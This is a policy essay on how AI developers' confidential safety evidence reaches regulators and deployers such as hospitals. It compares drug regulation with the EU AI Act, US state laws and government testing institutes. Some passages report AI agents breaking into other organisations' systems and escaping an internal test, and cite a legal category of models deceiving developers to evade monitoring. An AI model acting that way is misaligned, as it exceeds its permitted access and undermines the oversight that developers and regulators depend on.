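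American law doesn't generally require agencies to be this open, and in 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier for them to withhold companies' information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the federal food stamp programme. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and for 45 years lower courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance that it will stay private. It didn't decide whether the assurance is necessary.

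The American rule since Argus Leader is close to the opposite of the European one. The EMA asks a company what harm would follow from releasing a particular passage, while an American agency can start by asking whether companies usually keep such information private. If AI developers customarily keep their failure rates private and file them under a promise of confidentiality, a hospital that requests the rates may get nothing, even if no rival could use them.

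A 2016 amendment to the Act also tells agencies to withhold information only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, and courts disagree about how much that restores the old test. A separate criminal law forbids officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority, so an agency may not be free to publish even if it wants to. Legislators who set up a filing system can avoid much of the argument by stating at the start which parts of a filing will become public. As the Monsanto case showed, companies that know the terms when they file have a weak claim to compensation later.

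### Did openness reduce investment?

Drug companies warned that disclosure would discourage research. A rival could learn from a trial report how to design a trial and which patients to recruit, without paying for the failures that led to those choices. It might also use the report to seek approval in a country with weaker protection. PTC had a particular reason to worry because another drug company had requested its report.

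The available evidence doesn't show a collapse in research spending. Members of PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, reported spending about $53 billion on research in 2014 and $102 billion in 2021. Europe introduced Policy 0070 during those years, and it applies to American companies that sell there. Spending might have risen faster without the policy, and nobody can test that, but an effect large enough to justify keeping all trial reports secret should have been easier to see. The EMA's record on redactions also suggests that companies asked for more secrecy than they could justify.

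AI developers can fairly answer that drug companies have protection they lack. A patent stops rivals from selling the same molecule. Data exclusivity, a separate right, temporarily stops generic manufacturers from relying on the original company's trials. In the European Union, this period has generally been eight years. A drug company can therefore reveal how well its product works and still keep competitors out. A developer that relies on trade secrecy has no similar protection for a training method once it is published.

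That is a good argument against publishing training methods, but a much weaker one against publishing test results.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

A tablet is a fixed product, and the supplier of its ingredient may leave the process unchanged for years, so the FDA has time to study the file. The agency aims to review a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it, and an AI developer may replace its model in that time. The software company can also change the program's behaviour by rewriting its instructions, without changing the model's weights. A regulator would have to decide which changes require a new review, and sending customers a written notice of every change could overwhelm them.

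Medicine also has agreed measures of success. The FDA had each company's chosen measure on record, which allowed Turner and colleagues to show that journals had misreported trials. There is no standard measure for discharge letters, and a developer can try many tests and report only those with favourable results. Advance registration would help even so. Hospitals could ask a developer to state, before it sees any results, which tests it will run, how it will count errors and when it will report. This would reveal almost nothing about how the developer trained the model.

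The most important difference is that a company needs approval before it can sell a new medicine, while a developer of a general-purpose model usually needs no licence. Without a licensing requirement, nobody has to read a confidential file by a certain date, and a developer can keep selling its model even if its file is poor. Large buyers could apply similar but weaker pressure by refusing to buy until a reviewer they trust has read the file.

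FDA generally refuses to let an applicant for a biological medicine, such as a vaccine, rely on another company's confidential master file for the active substance. It expects the company that holds the licence to know and control the manufacturing process, because a small change in the process can alter the product in ways that tests of the finished product may miss. A language model is more like a vaccine than a simple chemical in this respect, because the same design trained on different data can behave quite differently. By that reasoning, a software company that sells the model to hospitals should know more about the developer's process than it would learn from a letter of authorisation.

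## Confidential filing with AI regulators

AI regulators can obtain some of the kinds of evidence that medicines regulators see, including test results and training methods. But they don't license general-purpose models, so deployers have no licensing decision to rely on.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep the technical documentation listed in Annex XI and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. For most models, this documentation covers the design, training data, computing power and energy use. If a model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the developer must also describe how it evaluated the model, the results, and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A hospital would learn more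 from this documentation than from the Annex XII documentation that software companies receive.

Without waiting for a request, developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice give the AI Office their framework for managing risk and a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on sale. They also promise to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

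Through the AI Office, the European Commission can put increasing pressure on a developer:

1. It can request documents and information (Article 91).
2. If the answers are insufficient, or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code (Article 92).
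3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Article 101).

The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access. Detailed rules on access, experts and confidential information took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

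### Who decides what is secret

Article 78 obliges everyone who applies the Act, including outside experts, to protect the trade secrets they learn. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. The duty of confidence doesn't stop them from issuing warnings. It also doesn't apply where the EU's trade secrets directive excuses a disclosure, such as one made to reveal wrongdoing and protect the public interest. The AI Office could therefore warn hospitals about a dangerous model, but Article 78 doesn't oblige it to.

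Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, read the article as limiting what officials pass on, not as allowing a developer to withhold information that the Act requires it to disclose. They also want an authority, not the developer, to decide what counts as secret. The developer would file a declaration for each secret it claims, together with the sensitive material. The AI Office or a national authority would check the claim against the legal definition and give a reasoned decision that a court could review. Even if the claim succeeded, the developer would have to publish intelligible information, such as the categories, sources, dates and languages of its data.

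Confidential filing would largely solve the problem of judging a secret without revealing it, because only the authority would see the secret. European courts already use this method in other areas of law. In *Antea Polska*, a 2022 case about public contracts, the EU Court of Justice held that a public buyer must make a bidder substantiate any claim that its documents are secret. If the information is secret, the buyer must still disclose its essential content in neutral form as far as possible.

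The comparison is weaker for a hospital because the people in these cases had rights to enforce, such as a losing bidder's right to challenge the award or, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, a customer's right to an explanation. A hospital has no right to see the Annex XI file, so the authority would have no request to weigh. Margoni and King focus mainly on the public summary of training data, where their procedure could help hospitals as well as copyright holders. They acknowledge that the procedure would need officials with enough time to run it.

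### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than the title implied. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler's law firm, which represents developers, found the office very cooperative before August.

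*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. The companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. If the report is right, it is some evidence that officials need the power to compel answers.

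Lawyers dispute how far that power reaches. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. As these lawyers read it, the AI Office could investigate models on sale but not the tests that went wrong.

Officials also depend on developers to report promptly. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

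*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". A recall would affect a hospital more than any document would, because the hospital might have to replace its discharge-letter program at short notice. Its contract should specify who pays for the replacement.

The complaint channels may be the most useful part of the European system for deployers. A software company can complain to the AI Office that a developer's documentation is inadequate, and anyone, including a hospital, can report a suspected breach. The AI Office can then compare that documentation with the developer's Annex XI file. Neither the software company nor the hospital would see the file, but the software company might get better documentation.

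### Reports to American states

California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act also require developers to report to officials.

| Law | What the developer reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally (large developers only) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule it sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
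| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same office or, in an emergency, an authority that can respond |
| RAISE | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

The summaries are unusual because they can cover models that the public has never used. The incident reports are less informative than they sound, because SB 53 counts only four kinds of event:

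- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

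A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A thief could therefore copy a model's weights without creating a reportable incident, if nobody got hurt. Harm to a patient from a wrong drug name in a discharge letter wouldn't count either. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would probably count only under the fourth heading, where the developer is the first to judge whether its model deceived it and how much risk that showed.

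SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised and aggregated information about them each year. A hospital may learn from this how many incidents were reported, but not whether its own supplier had one.

In California, the developer keeps the unredacted text of its framework, and the amendments to New York's act may have removed state officials' power to ask for the full text. A hospital shouldn't assume that any official has read the passages redacted from a published framework.

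From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will also require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. An auditor can read internal records that no state official has requested. But if the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily. A deployer therefore needs to know what standard the auditor applied before giving the result any weight.

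### Testing by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) are government institutes that test models themselves. CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently. Both work with developers under voluntary agreements, so the developer decides which models the institutes see, how early and with how much access.

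These tests can help deployers who never read the results. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. When combined with another kind of attack, the flaws let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

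The British institute publishes general findings and some results for named models, but holds back test questions and details that would help attackers. In May 2024 it reported on five models identified only by colour names, so a hospital couldn't tell which results applied to the model it used. The institute has said since its launch that it isn't a regulator and doesn't declare any system safe.

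The American centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more money.

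A separate federal testing scheme is even harder to assess. A presidential order asks companies to show powerful models to the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House finalised the voluntary framework for these tests in August but did not disclose its text, its measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". A deployer has good reason to agree, because it can't know what a model had to do to pass.

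Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is also to set up a White House system through which developers warn the government early of hacks and other failures (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force behind the system discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Six companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

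### Who reads the files

The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at METR spent about eleven weeks on a single question about Anthropic's research. With that many staff on each question, 36 people could pursue about 14 questions at once if they did nothing else.

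The AI Office can also get outside help. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 experts, who have signed confidentiality declarations. They advise part-time and can't replace permanent staff. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's reviewing, but AI developers pay no similar fee under the AI Act.

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In California, the reports go to an emergency agency that usually handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. The agency would need AI specialists to judge whether a developer's risk assessment is sound, though not to count incidents.

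### Leaks and requests for documents

Developers have reason to worry that files they submit to a regulator could be stolen. In late 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and stole documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine, some of which appeared online. An AI regulator can reduce the damage from such a theft by leaving the most valuable material with the developer. The AI Office, for instance, can test a model on the developer's servers without copying the weights.

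Under the Trade Secrets Act, a US federal official who reveals a company's secrets can also be imprisoned for up to a year and must be dismissed. However, Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* notes that the Act covers only disclosures "not authorized by law", so Congress can permit an agency to publish. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that this authority must come from Congress, either in a statute or in a regulation that Congress empowered the agency to make.

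Congress lets the National Transportation Safety Board disclose accident information that contains trade secrets, but bars the FDA from revealing how a company makes a drug. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and appears to have no authority like the safety board's to disclose trade secrets. If Congress wants hospitals to see failure rates from government tests, it should explicitly provide for their disclosure.

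A freedom-of-information request is unlikely to get deployers the documents a developer files confidentially with a regulator. After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, a passengers' group asked for the documents Boeing had given aviation regulators to get the aircraft flying again. In 2023 a federal appeals court let the regulators withhold them. Officials and the company had promised transparency, but the court didn't treat general promises as a commitment to publish confidential material. The passengers at least had the regulator's decision that the aircraft was fit to fly, but a hospital that was denied a developer's test records would have no such decision about the model.

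European rulings on the Medicines Agency's clinical trial reports favour disclosure more. But courts have let the Commission presume that its files in competition cases are confidential as a whole, and the Commission may argue the same for its investigations under the AI Act.

### No approval to rely on

None of the bodies described here approves general-purpose models for sale. The AI Office can force a developer to withdraw a model, but it may not have examined the models it leaves on the market. A developer can sign the Code of Practice to show that it complies with the Act, but this doesn't mean a regulator has found its model safe. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports or audits, but these don't lead to a licence.

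Some approvals cover finished systems. The FDA clears medical devices that contain AI, and the federal programme FedRAMP authorises cloud services after a security review that other agencies can reuse. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to show that they meet its standards, though most makers of stand-alone systems will assess themselves. Independent bodies will certify some other systems, including many medical devices. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Such a certificate would cover the product a hospital buys, but the product's maker would still depend on the model developer for information.

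China's system comes closer to the arrangement for medicines. Public AI services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. A company that builds an app on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure, much as a drug manufacturer relies on its supplier's file. But an approval helps a deployer only if the regulator tested for the failures the deployer cares about, and the Chinese assessment focuses heavily on forbidden content. A hospital would learn little from a model's registration about how well it handles drug names.

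### Would insurers and courts do better?

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that private companies do the checking instead. Governments would license these private regulators and set the results they must achieve, and the regulators would compete for developers' business. Private firms can pay specialists more than an agency can, and can change their tests faster. But developers might choose the most lenient firm, so the government would need the skill to catch lenient regulators.

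An insurer has a stronger reason to be strict, because it pays for the losses. An insurer that covered a hospital's losses from wrong drug names, for example, could read the developer's test records under an NDA, and the hospital could infer something about the risk from the price without seeing the records. But insurers currently have few past claims to base a price on, and several American insurers have sought to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

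Liability law could also lead developers to disclose evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This presumption gives a developer a much stronger reason to hand over its test records than a possible fine does.

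This right comes too late for the first patient, and because it belongs to injured people, a hospital can't use it to check a model before buying. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from recording failures. Liability is weaker still for catastrophic risks, because no company can pay for damage far beyond its worth, so officials have good reason to concentrate on catastrophes, as they mostly do now. For wrong drug names, a hospital will probably get more from an insurer or a well-drafted contract than from today's confidential filings.
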